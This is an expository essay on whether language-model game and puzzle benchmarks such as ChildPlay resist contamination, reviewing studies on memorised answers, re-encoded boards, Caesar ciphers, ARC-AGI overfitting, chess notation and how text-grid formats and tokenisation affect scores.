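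These results give some indirect support to Waugh's argument. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of the 30 shared puzzles in a single attempt but 30% of them interactively. A model that had memorised the solutions wouldn't have needed the feedback, so Opus was probably working them out. The evidence is weaker for models that did well in a single attempt, since they could have reasoned their way to the answers or remembered them. About half of the 300 puzzles were not solved by any model.

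The custom of withholding solutions is stronger for some kinds of pencil puzzle than for others. According to Sakana AI's *Sudoku-Bench*, a benchmark of difficult Sudokus, the web has thousands of hours of material in which people solve such puzzles and explain their reasoning. But the best model in Waugh's tests solved only five of the 15 Sudokus, so exposure to many puzzles of this type evidently wasn't enough for the models to solve new ones reliably.

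The custom also doesn't stop a developer from producing the answers. The solving program that Waugh used is public, so anyone could run it on a collection of puzz.link addresses and train a model on solutions that no member of the community ever posted.

### What publication changes

The public code page for Waugh's own release, Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), includes the 300 test puzzles and a link to the full collection of 62,231, with a move-by-move solution to each. The company also put replays of the models' interactive attempts online, according to its launch announcement, *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026). Solutions to the test puzzles may have been scarce before March 2026, but anyone can now download them.

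The models in the launch tests were already available when the data came out, so the release can't have affected their scores. The argument from etiquette no longer applies to models trained later.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions, creates a further problem because it doesn't need an answer key. A program checks whether the model's solution obeys the puzzle's rules. Approximate Labs provides software for training models this way, and the example in its instructions loads the 300 test puzzles. A developer who copied the example unchanged would train their model on the test puzzles.

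Publishing a benchmark's boards as ASCII text can make them more likely to enter training data than publishing them as pictures. Text boards take up little space, and a crawler can store them without image processing. A pipeline that keeps only text would discard a picture of a board but might keep the same board in ASCII.

Benchmark owners can avoid this problem by publishing the rules of a task and generating new items for each round of testing. Old items can then leak without affecting the next round, as long as the generator can produce enough different items.

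### Testing with new items

In *clembench2024*, Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024) replaced the content of every game in a set of conversational games for language models before a new round of testing. The games include guessing a hidden word and describing a five-by-five grid of characters so that another player can pick it out from three. Some games only needed new words from an existing list, while others needed a little manual work, such as drawing new images.

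Beyer and colleagues compared the rankings of the nineteen models that took part in both the earlier round and the new one. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair of models is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Tau was 0.71, which means that, ignoring ties, about 146 of the 171 pairs kept their order and 25 swapped. Beyer and colleagues took this as a sign that the benchmark measures skill at the games rather than familiarity with particular items.

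If every model had memorised some of the old items, contamination would have raised all their scores, and new items would lower them without necessarily changing the ranking much. Some scores did fall, including that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which went from 60.90 to 51.09 out of 100, but the score of the open model OpenChat 3.5 rose from 19.72 to 23.64.

We can't tell how much of this was due to the new items, because Beyer and colleagues had also corrected some of the rules for reading and scoring the models' replies. A cleaner experiment would test the same models on both old and new items under identical rules and compare their average scores. If the two sets were equally hard, a drop on the new items would be evidence of contamination.

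### How many items a generator can make

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) try to prove in *BEYONDBENCH* that generated problems are unlikely to be in training data already. Their program creates problems for 44 tasks, including arithmetic, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, and checks the solutions. They say every task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems, and argue that even a corpus of 10¹² examples would have less than a one in 1,000 chance of containing any given new problem.

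They also give a formula for the chance that a fixed test set is contaminated:

1 − e^(−nN/M)

Here n is the number of test items, N the size of the training corpus and M the number of possible problems. The formula gives the chance of at least one match, not the share of the test that has leaked. With the paper's limits of N = 10¹² and M = 10¹⁵, a test of 1,000 new problems would have a 63% chance of at least one match, but a single match could change the score by only 0.1 percentage points.

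The formula also assumes that the training examples are a random sample of all possible problems. This is reasonable for a newly generated problem, which could be in the corpus only by chance. But the formula greatly understates the risk for a published test set, whose items can enter the corpus together when somebody copies the file.

Srivastava and colleagues reach the figure of 10¹⁵ by counting combinations of settings and random seeds. A seed is a number that determines a generator's random choices. Different seeds can produce the same problem, so the count may exceed the number of distinct problems. A Tic-Tac-Toe generator could accept 10¹⁵ seeds and still produce only 5,478 different positions.

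Srivastava and colleagues claim that each of their hardest tasks has more than 10³⁰ possible problems. One of these tasks is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. For models that can write up to 32,000 tokens, they use at most eight discs. Eight discs on three pegs have 3⁸ = 6,561 legal arrangements, so even if any arrangement could be the start and any other the goal, there would be only about 43 million problems of that size. It is unclear where the rest would come from. The usual version, which moves the whole stack from the first peg to the last, has only one problem for each number of discs.

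Srivastava and colleagues also used the same seed, 42, in all their experiments so that others could reproduce them. Anyone with the same code and settings can therefore recreate the test problems, and a developer who generated training data with the default seed might include them by accident. A benchmark owner could keep one seed for comparing results over time and choose a new one for each check on contamination.

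New seeds stop a model from memorising the test boards, but it can still train on similar ones. *LMGAME-BENCH* trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on small, randomly generated Sokoban boards written as text. Its success rate on a separate set of boards of the same size rose from 11.3% to 24.2%. Some of this gain may be skill at Sokoban and some may be familiarity with the format, and counting the test boards that match training data can't separate the two.

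## Whether new symbols hide a familiar task

Even if text boards were rare in training data, a model might still use what it had learned about a game elsewhere. ChildPlay's claim therefore depends on its second premise, that this knowledge doesn't carry over to an encoded board.

In the earlier noughts and crosses board, "&", "7" and "=" stand for X, O and an empty square. A model that has memorised the original grid and its answer may get no help from this version, because the string it memorised is gone. A model that knows the benchmark's format can still recognise the three rows of three and the wording of the question, which haven't changed. A model that knows how to play noughts and crosses can play almost as well as before, because the prompt has to explain whose symbols are whose and that three in a row wins.

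### Memorised answers

Superficial changes to a test item don't stop a model from using a memorised answer. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), which Angulo and colleagues cite, showed this with rephrased items from MMLU, HumanEval and GSM-8k, a set of school mathematics problems. But a reworded question usually keeps the names, numbers and facts of the original, whereas a board in new symbols may share no characters with the old one.

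Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, made more thorough changes, and to the test instead of the training data. They used two famous logic puzzles, "Einstein" and "Zebra", whose solutions appear on many web pages. The solver fills in a five-by-five grid using clues about matters such as which person owns which pet. Beyer and Reed kept the logic of the clues but changed the words. In some versions they replaced one to five whole categories, for example turning drinks into hobbies. In others they kept the categories and replaced the items, so that yellow became azure.

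GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini completed the original Einstein grid almost perfectly, but got only about 20% of the squares right when all five categories changed, or when the categories stayed and only the items changed. Filling in each row at random would also get 20% right on average. A puzzle that uses azure is no harder to reason about than one that uses yellow, so the two models had evidently been remembering the solution. Beyer and Reed made only three versions with each kind of change, but an unlucky choice of words is unlikely to explain a fall from nearly 100% to chance.

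Rewording the sentences around the nouns had no such effect. Most models did better on the Zebra puzzle after Beyer and Reed made its phrasing more uniform, and GPT-4o-mini got 97% of the squares right. The models' memory of the puzzle seems to have been tied to its nouns.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 could handle one or two changed categories in the Einstein puzzle. Beyer and Reed found that in its wrong answers to partly changed puzzles, the unchanged rows were all correct and the mistakes were in the changed ones. Because the clues link the rows to each other, a model using logic alone would not be expected to do better on the unchanged rows. R1 had apparently matched the puzzle to the original and reused the parts of its solution that still fitted.

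This is the best evidence for ChildPlay's premise. If a benchmark replaces everything distinctive about an item, a model may be unable to use a memorised answer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, though, and a stronger model might recognise the famous puzzle's structure, or solve the new version without relying on memory.

### Knowledge of the subject

A model can also have an unfair advantage on a question it has never seen. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, studied this with 82 problems from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives phrases in a little-known language with their English translations, and the solver must work out the grammar and translate new phrases. A model that already knows the language can translate them without working out the grammar from the examples.

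Khouja and colleagues respelled the languages by replacing letters with other letters, using up to six randomly drawn substitutions for each problem, and removed the languages' names. The substitutions had to follow rules that experts wrote for each problem, because a careless substitution could make the problem unsolvable. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" changes to suit the last vowel of the word. It is "-siz" after e or i and "-suz" after o or u, and each of the two other vowel pairs has its own form. The vowels in each pair sound alike in certain ways, so a solver can find the pattern. A substitution could exchange one pair for another as long as it kept each pair together.

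The best models got about 59% of the original questions right and at most 48% of the respelled ones. Some of this difference comes from the strangeness of the new spellings. In a trial with 172 people on six of the easier problems, those who received a respelled version scored 5.7 percentage points lower. Reasoning models lost 5.8 points on the same six problems, about as much as the people did, so the results on these problems give little evidence that the models relied on knowledge of the languages.

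Other results point more clearly to such knowledge. When Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, but only 2% of the respelled ones. It could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without examples because it knew Welsh. The losses from respelling also tended to be large for widely spoken languages, with scores falling by 59 percentage points on both the Japanese and the Finnish problem. Among the harder problems, languages with more speakers showed larger losses.

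Khouja and colleagues also tested five problems from the 2025 Olympiad before anyone had published them online. Scores fell by a similar amount, so the models were not just recalling the Olympiad's answers. The researchers also checked whether the new spellings lowered scores by splitting into awkward tokens. Making Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, read one character at a time didn't improve its scores, but this is weak evidence because the model got at most 9% of questions right in any condition.

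Respelling works here because the letters connect the problem to the model's knowledge. Once "Gymru" is respelled as an unknown string, a model can't easily link it to Wales. But in noughts and crosses, the useful knowledge is about lines, corners and the centre, and doesn't depend on the letters X and O.

### Known games in a new notation

The most direct test of this point comes from a master's thesis, *Automatically Testing the Out-of-Distribution Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs/AGI Systems* (Vonderlind, 2024). Vonderlind wrote a program that invents grid games by combining random rules for moving, winning and losing. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet on 500 positions from these games, 500 from Tic-Tac-Toe in its usual form, and 500 from Tic-Tac-Toe in the format of the invented games, without Xs and Os.

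A search program rated each move from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and illegal moves scored 0. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.27 on the new games and between 0.63 and 0.77 on Tic-Tac-Toe. According to Vonderlind, the unusual format changed the Tic-Tac-Toe scores only slightly. If so, the models still used their knowledge of the game despite the new notation.

The size of that difference is uncertain. Vonderlind's results table has identical figures, to four decimal places, for both versions of Tic-Tac-Toe. This contradicts his text and is probably a copying error. Claude's 0.77 can't be right either, because it is higher than the model's average for legal moves alone (0.71).

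The gap between Tic-Tac-Toe and the new games is also a poor measure of how much familiarity helps. The models made illegal moves in 71% to 78% of the new positions, but their legal moves averaged above 0.92. Any empty square is a legal move in Tic-Tac-Toe, while the invented games put conditions on moves. The new games may therefore have been harder to play legally, regardless of how familiar the models were with them.

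Chess offers a cleaner comparison because it has a standard text notation of its own. Forsyth–Edwards Notation, or FEN, lists the board row by row, with letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares. This is the start of a game:

```
rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1
```

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to evaluate 500 chess positions twice, once from the FEN string and once from an English description listing every piece and its square. They counted a model's two evaluations of a position as consistent if the difference was no more than 300 centipawns, the value of three pawns. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of positions and Grok 4.1 Fast, the lowest, on 54.2%.

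This suggests that most of the models can connect the two notations, but the test was lenient. The positions came from the first four to ten moves of ordinary games, when usually neither side is far ahead. A model that called every position equal would have been consistent every time.

Rotating the board was much more disruptive. Hu and colleagues removed the pawns from another 500 positions and rotated the boards by 180 degrees, which changes the value of a pawnless position little or not at all. No model gave consistent evaluations for more than 10.6% of the pairs. Together, the six models refused to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated boards, compared with 355 of the originals. In 818 cases they wrongly said that one side had more than one king.

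The false reports of extra kings suggest that the model often misread the rotated boards, even though they were in the same notation as the originals. A familiar notation therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can read a board, and an inconsistent answer doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original position.

### New positions in a familiar notation

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the notation fixed and varied how familiar the positions were. They used 500 positions that had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, 500 that arose after ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces scattered at random. All 1,500 were in FEN. These are the percentages of replies that were illegal moves, with the models' reasoning set to its lowest level:

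| Model | Common positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |

The rules for legal moves are the same in all three groups, but the models broke them far more often on strange boards. This suggests that their knowledge of chess was partly tied to familiar arrangements of the pieces. Some of Claude's errors were only in how it wrote the move. These made up 14.4% of its replies and counted as illegal. The scattered boards also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as which pieces are present, so unfamiliarity may not be the only cause.

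When Pleiss and colleagues raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate, its moves weakened its position by 72% less on average, but it still played far worse on scattered boards than on common ones. They didn't test other ways of writing the positions. Their results suggest that a benchmark can make prior knowledge of chess less useful by changing the positions, without changing the notation.

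New positions don't help much if they closely resemble the ones a model trained on. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a tiny model with 25 million parameters, on 13.3 million chess puzzles and their best moves, after removing every position that was also in the test. KinGPT still found a good move in 81.7% of the 600 test positions, which all came from puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves. Tang attributes this to pattern-matching rather than a deeper understanding of chess. It looks like distributional contamination, since the positions were new but their type was very familiar.

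A second version of KinGPT, which Tang trained on positions from whole games between chess programs, found a good move only 2.2% of the time. This might show that skill at puzzles depends on training with puzzles, but the second version also had only about 1/244 as many training positions.

KinGPT reads one character at a time and had no training in English or anything else before it trained on chess positions. So even a very small model can learn a board notation from scratch if it has enough examples, and a developer who has a benchmark's generator can produce as many as it needs.

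### Gemini and the ARC colours

A text encoding can itself become familiar. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks whose first two versions consist of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every square has one of ten values. People usually see these values as colours, but language models receive them as integers in nested lists. This made-up grid is in the same format:

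```
[[3, 3, 3, 3],
 [3, 6, 6, 3],
 [3, 6, 6, 3],
 [3, 3, 3, 3]]
```

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model in its most intensive reasoning mode. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, but the model's reasoning on one puzzle included the words "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", and it predicted a magenta square on green. ARC-AGI uses those colours for 3 and 6.

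The model is unlikely to have guessed, because picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both numbers one time in 90. It also wasn't following the numbering that most text terminals use, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model was trained on enough ARC material to recognise the benchmark from the layout of the integers alone. They call this a new form of overfitting. The final scores come from private puzzles, so the model needn't have seen any of the test items. But if the public and private puzzles are very similar, a model trained heavily on the public ones will do better on the private ones. They believe this is now happening with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, though they can't tell whether developers intended it.

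They also believe that it helps models solve the puzzles, but acknowledge that they can't say precisely how much. The colour names don't show that it helps, because a model might recognise the benchmark, label the numbers with colours out of habit and still have to work out the rule. Recognition would be more useful if it led the model to try the kinds of rules common in the public puzzles.

A further test would be to shuffle the ten numbers before each puzzle, using the same substitution in all of its grids. Most rules would still work, because a shape can be moved or copied in any colour. A lower score would suggest that the model had been relying on the usual numbers. If the score stayed the same, the model might still be helped by recognising the task, since pairs of small grids filled with the digits 0 to 9 look like ARC-AGI whichever digit stands for green.

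ChildPlay's boards could also stop hiding the task. A distinctive layout works only on models that haven't seen it in training, and once the benchmark is well known, a model can use the layout to identify where the question comes from.

### New games mistaken for old ones

The third version of ARC-AGI replaces the puzzles with 135 small interactive games, each designed by hand to be new. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules by trying things out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%.

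Both models repeatedly interpreted the new games as familiar ones, including Tetris, Sokoban, Frogger, Pong and Breakout. GPT-5.5 mistook one game for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, but the game was about combining keys. The model based its theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance and wasted moves testing that theory.

In these cases earlier knowledge lowered the score, whereas contamination usually raises it. A model that looks for a known game behind every unfamiliar grid will often be wrong about ARC-AGI-3, whose games are new. But the same habit would lead it to correctly identify a disguised Connect Four board, which weakens ChildPlay's premise.

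The evidence is mostly qualitative. AI tools first reviewed the records, and people then checked the findings. GPT-5.5 didn't show its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize used a separate set-up that encouraged it to describe its thinking. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) offers a competing explanation for the low scores, attributing failures on ARC-AGI-3 mainly to models misreading the grid. Both explanations could be true, since a model that misreads a grid could more easily mistake it for a familiar game.

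### Fixed and fresh encodings

A benchmark can use one published encoding for every test or draw a new one each time. An experiment with Caesar ciphers shows why the choice matters. A Caesar cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "board" becomes "erdug" with a shift of 3 and "hugxj" with a shift of 6. The procedure is the same for any shift, but a shift of 3 is much more common on the web.

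Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, asked several models to encode and decode short texts, half of them in English words and half in nonsense words. Most of the models failed almost completely. These are GPT-4o's results with the prompt that suited it best, in per cent:

| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding into English words | 100 | 80 | 68 |
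| Encoding English words | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Decoding into nonsense words | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| Encoding nonsense words | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Musawi and Lu think that GPT-4o had memorised how certain English words look with a shift of 3. The encoding results are the best evidence for this. When a model decodes a message into English, it can get a few letters wrong and still guess the word. It can't do this when encoding, because the output isn't English. Yet GPT-4o scored 64% with a shift of 3 and 0% with the other two shifts. It had little success with nonsense words at any shift, so it hadn't just become better at shifting letters by three places.

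An encoding that never changes has the same problem as the shift of 3. It may be unfamiliar when the benchmark comes out, but papers, code and discussions will then spread examples of it. ChildPlay's encoding is fixed, and its Xs and Os were familiar from the start. Using new symbols for every test, as Khouja and colleagues did with spellings, gives no single encoding time to become common.

New symbols hide a familiar task less well in games than in language problems. A solver can work out the grammar of respelled Welsh without learning which letter stands for which, so the test's owner can keep the key secret. A game prompt has to explain its symbols, because a player who doesn't know which pieces are theirs can't choose a move. A model can then rewrite the board in Xs and Os and use anything it memorized about the original game.

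GPT-4o could already do part of this translation. When Musawi and Lu asked it for a table matching each letter to its replacement, nearly every reply was in a usable form, and all of those tables were correct. It was much worse at applying the tables, and got only 2% of the final answers right for English words with a shift of 9. But all the Python programs it wrote for the same task worked, so a model that could run its own code would have had no trouble, and translating a nine-square board is easier still.

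A benchmark could disguise the rules as well as the symbols. Suppose two players take turns to claim a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is noughts and crosses, as the following square shows:

```
2 7 6
9 5 1
4 3 8
```

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three numbers does. In the noughts and crosses position used earlier, X holds 2 (the top-left corner) and 5 (the centre), O holds 6 and 4, and X's winning move is 8. The rules don't mention a board, so advice about corners and the centre is no use until the player sees the connection to noughts and crosses. But the number game is well known among fans of mathematical puzzles, so it may be in a model's training data, and it tests arithmetic as well as strategy.

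Whichever disguise a benchmark uses, a lower score on the disguised version doesn't reveal how much the model had been relying on prior knowledge, because the disguise may also make the task harder. Khouja and colleagues dealt with this by testing people. Another way is to add a newly invented game and write both games in ordinary and in fresh symbols. The estimate is then:

(familiar game, ordinary − familiar game, fresh) − (new game, ordinary − new game, fresh)

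If switching to new symbols lowered a model's score from 90% to 70% on the familiar game and from 60% to 50% on the new one, the extra loss of 10 percentage points would be a rough measure of how much the symbols had hidden the game's familiarity. This assumes that the new symbols make both boards equally hard to read. Vonderlind's thesis includes three of the four conditions needed for this calculation, but not new games in ordinary Xs and Os.

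## How the text format changes the score

ChildPlay's fourth premise is that the text format itself has little effect on the score. If that is wrong, a lower score after encoding could mean either that the model can no longer use a memorised answer or that it has misread the board.

### From a grid to a line of tokens

Take this four-by-four board:

```
....
..X.
.XX.
....
```

Written as a single sequence with its three line breaks, the 4×4 board is 19 characters long. A square's right-hand neighbour is the next character, but its lower neighbour comes five characters later. On a board with n columns this distance is n + 1, so vertical neighbours are further apart on wider boards.

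A model could learn to look a fixed distance back or ahead, but tokenizers often merge neighbouring characters, and then the distance varies. Suppose a tokenizer has single tokens for "....", ".." and "XX". With a bar between tokens, the board becomes:

```
....
..|X|.
.|XX|.
....
```

If each line break is also a token, the X in the second row is the fourth token. The X below it is the second half of the eighth token, and the empty square above it is part of the first. The model can identify which squares line up only if it has learned from its training how many characters each token stands for.

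*Stuck in the Matrix* (Bai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's tokenizer can merge up to 32 full stops into one token, though it often splits shorter runs in two. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study that trained models on chess, describes a similar problem at the ends of rows. The Qwen and Llama tokenizers treat a full stop (an empty square) and the line break after it as one token, but a "p" (a black pawn) and a line break as two. The length of a row in tokens therefore depends on whether its last square is empty. Putting a space before every line break solves the problem, but the researchers discovered this too late to use it in their own training.

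### The same puzzles in different formats

Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026), in *TopoBench*, measured how much the format matters. Their benchmark has six families of puzzles:

- Flow Free: join matching dots with paths that don't cross and that fill the board.
- Bridges: connect numbered islands with the right number of bridges.
- Loopy: draw a single closed loop that follows numerical clues.
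- Galaxies: divide the grid into regions with rotational symmetry.
- Undead: place monsters so that the right number are visible from each edge, sometimes through mirrors.
- Pattern: fill in squares to match the run lengths given for each row and column.

The 900 puzzles include 50 from each family at each of three difficulty levels. Nine models received them as ASCII grids, with the rules and one solved example. The models could write up to 100,000 tokens per puzzle but couldn't run code. The best model, GPT-5 Mini, solved 24% of the hard puzzles.

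Maniparambil and colleagues then gave the models the same puzzles with an integer for each symbol and commas between the integers. In this format, the board above could look like this:

```
0,0,0,0
0,0,1,0
0,1,1,0
0,0,0,0
```

This takes more tokens, but the tokens line up with the squares and every row has about the same number. Here are the ASCII scores of the three strongest models in per cent, with the change in percentage points after the switch to integers:

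| Puzzle | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow Free | 28.7 (+5.3) | 30.0 (+8.0) | 42.7 (+8.0) |
| Bridges | 74.0 (+17.3) | 68.7 (+12.0) | 58.0 (+37.3) |
| Loopy | 8.7 (+7.3) | 10.7 (+12.0) | 6.0 (+7.3) |
| Galaxies | 1.3 (+28.0) | 19.3 (+15.3) | 5.3 (+32.0) |
| Undead | 44.0 (−26.0) | 73.3 (−8.7) | 29.3 (−6.0) |
| Pattern | 52.7 (−8.7) | 75.3 (−22.0) | 66.0 (+3.3) |

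Each change has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 11 points, so the individual gains on Flow Free could be due to chance. The gains on Bridges and Galaxies, DeepSeek's loss on Undead, and GPT-5 Mini's loss on Pattern are too large to be due to chance.

Tokenisation may explain the gains, but it can't explain the losses. Integers also remove any hint of what a symbol means, which may matter more in a puzzle with several kinds of monster. Some models may also have had more practice with number grids, since Gemini 3 Deep Think recognised ARC-AGI from its format, nested lists of integers. Maniparambil and colleagues also tried that format, with broadly similar results.

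Changing the format can raise a score as well as lower it. Suppose a benchmark's owner switched leaked Bridges puzzles from ASCII to integers to disguise them. The integer format is easier, so it could offset the loss of memorised answers, and the owner might wrongly conclude that nothing had leaked.

The effect is even larger for mazes. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on mazes written as character grids and as lists of which squares connect. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the five-by-five mazes from the lists but only 34% from the grids. For seven-by-seven mazes, the figures were 80% and 16%.

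Merged tokens probably aren't the main cause here, because each symbol in these grids was in its own quotation marks and followed by a comma. But a list of connections also solves part of the task by stating where the model can go next. With a grid, the model has to find the walls and work this out.

The effect of the format depends on the model. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini did 15% better with an ASCII board than with one drawn in Unicode chess symbols, and a further 6.7% better with FEN, the one-line chess notation. Grok 3 Mini did about equally well with all three.

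### Misreading the board

Bai and colleagues started their study after watching models play 2048 and Connect Four from text boards. The models understood the strategy but made invalid moves because they misread the position. In Connect Four, they sometimes failed to work out where a piece would land. Similar errors could explain some of the low scores in ChildPlay.

To study reading separately from strategy, Bai and colleagues designed five simple tasks. In the simplest, the model had to say which quarter of a grid contained an X. The grids ranged from two-by-two to 300-by-300. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80% on the five smallest sizes to 22% on the five largest, no better than guessing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 98% to about 60%, with or without extended thinking. Across all five tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 42.7 percentage points.

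The models usually named the quarter of the grid that matched where they thought the X was. Most of their errors came from misreading the X's position, not from faulty reasoning about it. These results are weaker evidence about ordinary games, whose boards are much smaller than most of the grids in the study.

Removing the spaces between squares improved accuracy on this task. The tokenizer then merged long runs of full stops into a few tokens, which left less to count and made the X stand out. The same change made a word-search task harder, because the tokenizer merged neighbouring letters into chunks that rarely matched the hidden word. A format that suits one task can therefore be a bad choice for another, even with the same model and grid size.

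In an informal trial, a programmer connected Claude to an old text version of Dwarf Fortress, expecting it to do better there than in a game with graphics. Claude could work the menus once it had colour information, but the map, a mixture of symbols and colour codes, confused it. The programmer then switched to Angband, a dungeon game with a simpler map, but Claude walked into walls, went the wrong way and couldn't catch a cat it was chasing. Numbering the rows and supplying coordinates helped, but Claude got lost unless it asked for coordinates after every move. Claude Opus 4.1 had similar trouble.

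### Taking the grid away

Maniparambil and colleagues tested whether models did better when they didn't have to keep rereading a grid. They gave DeepSeek V3.2 the 50 hard Bridges puzzles as ASCII, along with tools that tracked the board. One tool made a move, and another redrew the current board in ASCII. A third returned structured data showing how many bridges each island had and how many it still needed. Others listed the legal moves and the groups of connected islands. None of the tools suggested which move to make.

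| Tools available | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Moves and redrawn grid | 26% |
| Moves, redrawn grid and island summary | 42% |
| Moves and island summary | 46% |
| All tools | 50% |
| All tools except redrawn grid | 50% |

Removing the redrawn grid raised the score from 42% to 46% when the model had the island summary, and made no difference when it had all the other tools. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in Bridges is extracting the constraints from the grid, not reasoning about them. Consistent with this, DeepSeek's written reasoning without tools typically began by turning the grid into a list of islands and equations, then worked from those without redrawing the board.

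The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. With 50 puzzles, the rise from 42% to 46% is a difference of two puzzles. The structured tools also counted bridges and found connected groups for the model, so some of the improvement may have come from that help rather than from the new format. The original puzzle was in ASCII throughout, so the test shows that a redrawn grid added little, but it doesn't show how the model would have done without any grid.

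### Training and newer models

A text grid is sometimes the easier format. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models where one object lay relative to another in layouts of two to eight objects. Four of six models answered more accurately from an ASCII grid than from a description in English. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 90.1% with the grid and 85.8% with the description. A small grid can save the model from having to combine several sentences, such as "the lamp is left of the chair" and "the chair is above the box".

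The models were worse at drawing grids than at reading them, so Huang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 examples of turning descriptions into grids. The share of relationships it drew correctly rose from 29.2% to 67.9%. Its accuracy on questions about English descriptions, which it answered without drawing, rose from 75.0% to 82.2%. It also improved on three outside tests of spatial reasoning, none of which used ASCII.

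Training the model to describe grids improved its reading more directly. The accuracy of its descriptions rose from 55.8% to 66.5%, and its accuracy on questions about grids rose from 83.2% to 87.4%. Training it only to draw grids lowered its accuracy on those questions to 78.6%, so practice with grids doesn't improve every skill that involves them.

The newest models have little trouble reading small boards. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It presented every board both as an image and as text, and tested reading separately from planning. On text boards from 6×6 to 12×12, GPT-6.1 gave the correct row and column of a marked square 99.2% of the time, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 100% of the time.

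With text boards, and a fresh board after every few moves, these two models solved 85.3% and 84.0% of the levels respectively. Nearly all their failures ended with a box in a position that made the level unsolvable, which suggests poor planning. Using images instead of text made little difference to their scores.

Smaller models can apply a game's rules correctly but fail to find the relevant squares on a text board. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct correctly predicted the result of a single move from a text board only 22.0% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the board with a description of the next two squares, it was right 96.3% of the time. After training on 20,000 text examples of single moves, it scored 98.7% with the board but still solved almost no complete levels.

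The reading problem therefore depends at least partly on training, and a benchmark's scores can rise over the years because models read grids better, even if they play no better. Misreading is now a less likely explanation when a current leading model scores low on a small, clearly laid-out board. But Zhang and colleagues used symbols close to the usual ones for Sokoban, such as "#" for a wall and "$" for a box, and didn't test whether the models read equally well when every symbol is new.

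### Separating memory from reading

The earlier comparison between a familiar game and a new one also works for individual items, and can separate lost memory from poor reading. In this two-by-two test, the evaluator takes some items that the model has seen in training and some that it hasn't, and presents both groups in the original notation and in the new encoding. Suppose the scores are:

| | Original notation | Encoded | Fall |
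|---|---|---|---|
| Seen items | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Unseen items | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

The model can't have memorised the answers to the unseen items, so the 15-point fall on those is an estimate of the reading cost. If encoding makes the seen items harder to read by the same amount, reading also accounts for 15 points of the fall there. The rest is lost advantage from exposure:

(80 − 50) − (60 − 45) = 15

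In the table, the model scored 20 points higher on seen items than on unseen ones in the original notation, and five points higher after encoding. The encoding therefore removed 15 points, or three quarters, of the advantage. An evaluator who looked only at the 30-point fall would have thought it removed twice as much.

This assumes that the seen and unseen items are equally hard, which they may not be. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, points out that easy items tend to be shorter and more formulaic, and are more likely to recur online. Suppose the model has memorised nothing, but scores 80% on the seen items and 60% on the unseen ones because the seen items are easier. If misreading spoils a quarter of its correct answers, the scores fall to 60% and 45%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, and the test would wrongly count those five points as a lost advantage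 from exposure.

One remedy in *Excess Separability* is to measure each item's difficulty with a panel of other models that can't have trained on the benchmark, then pick two groups of equal difficulty. Groups of boards should also match in board size and number of pieces, since both can affect how hard a position is to read.

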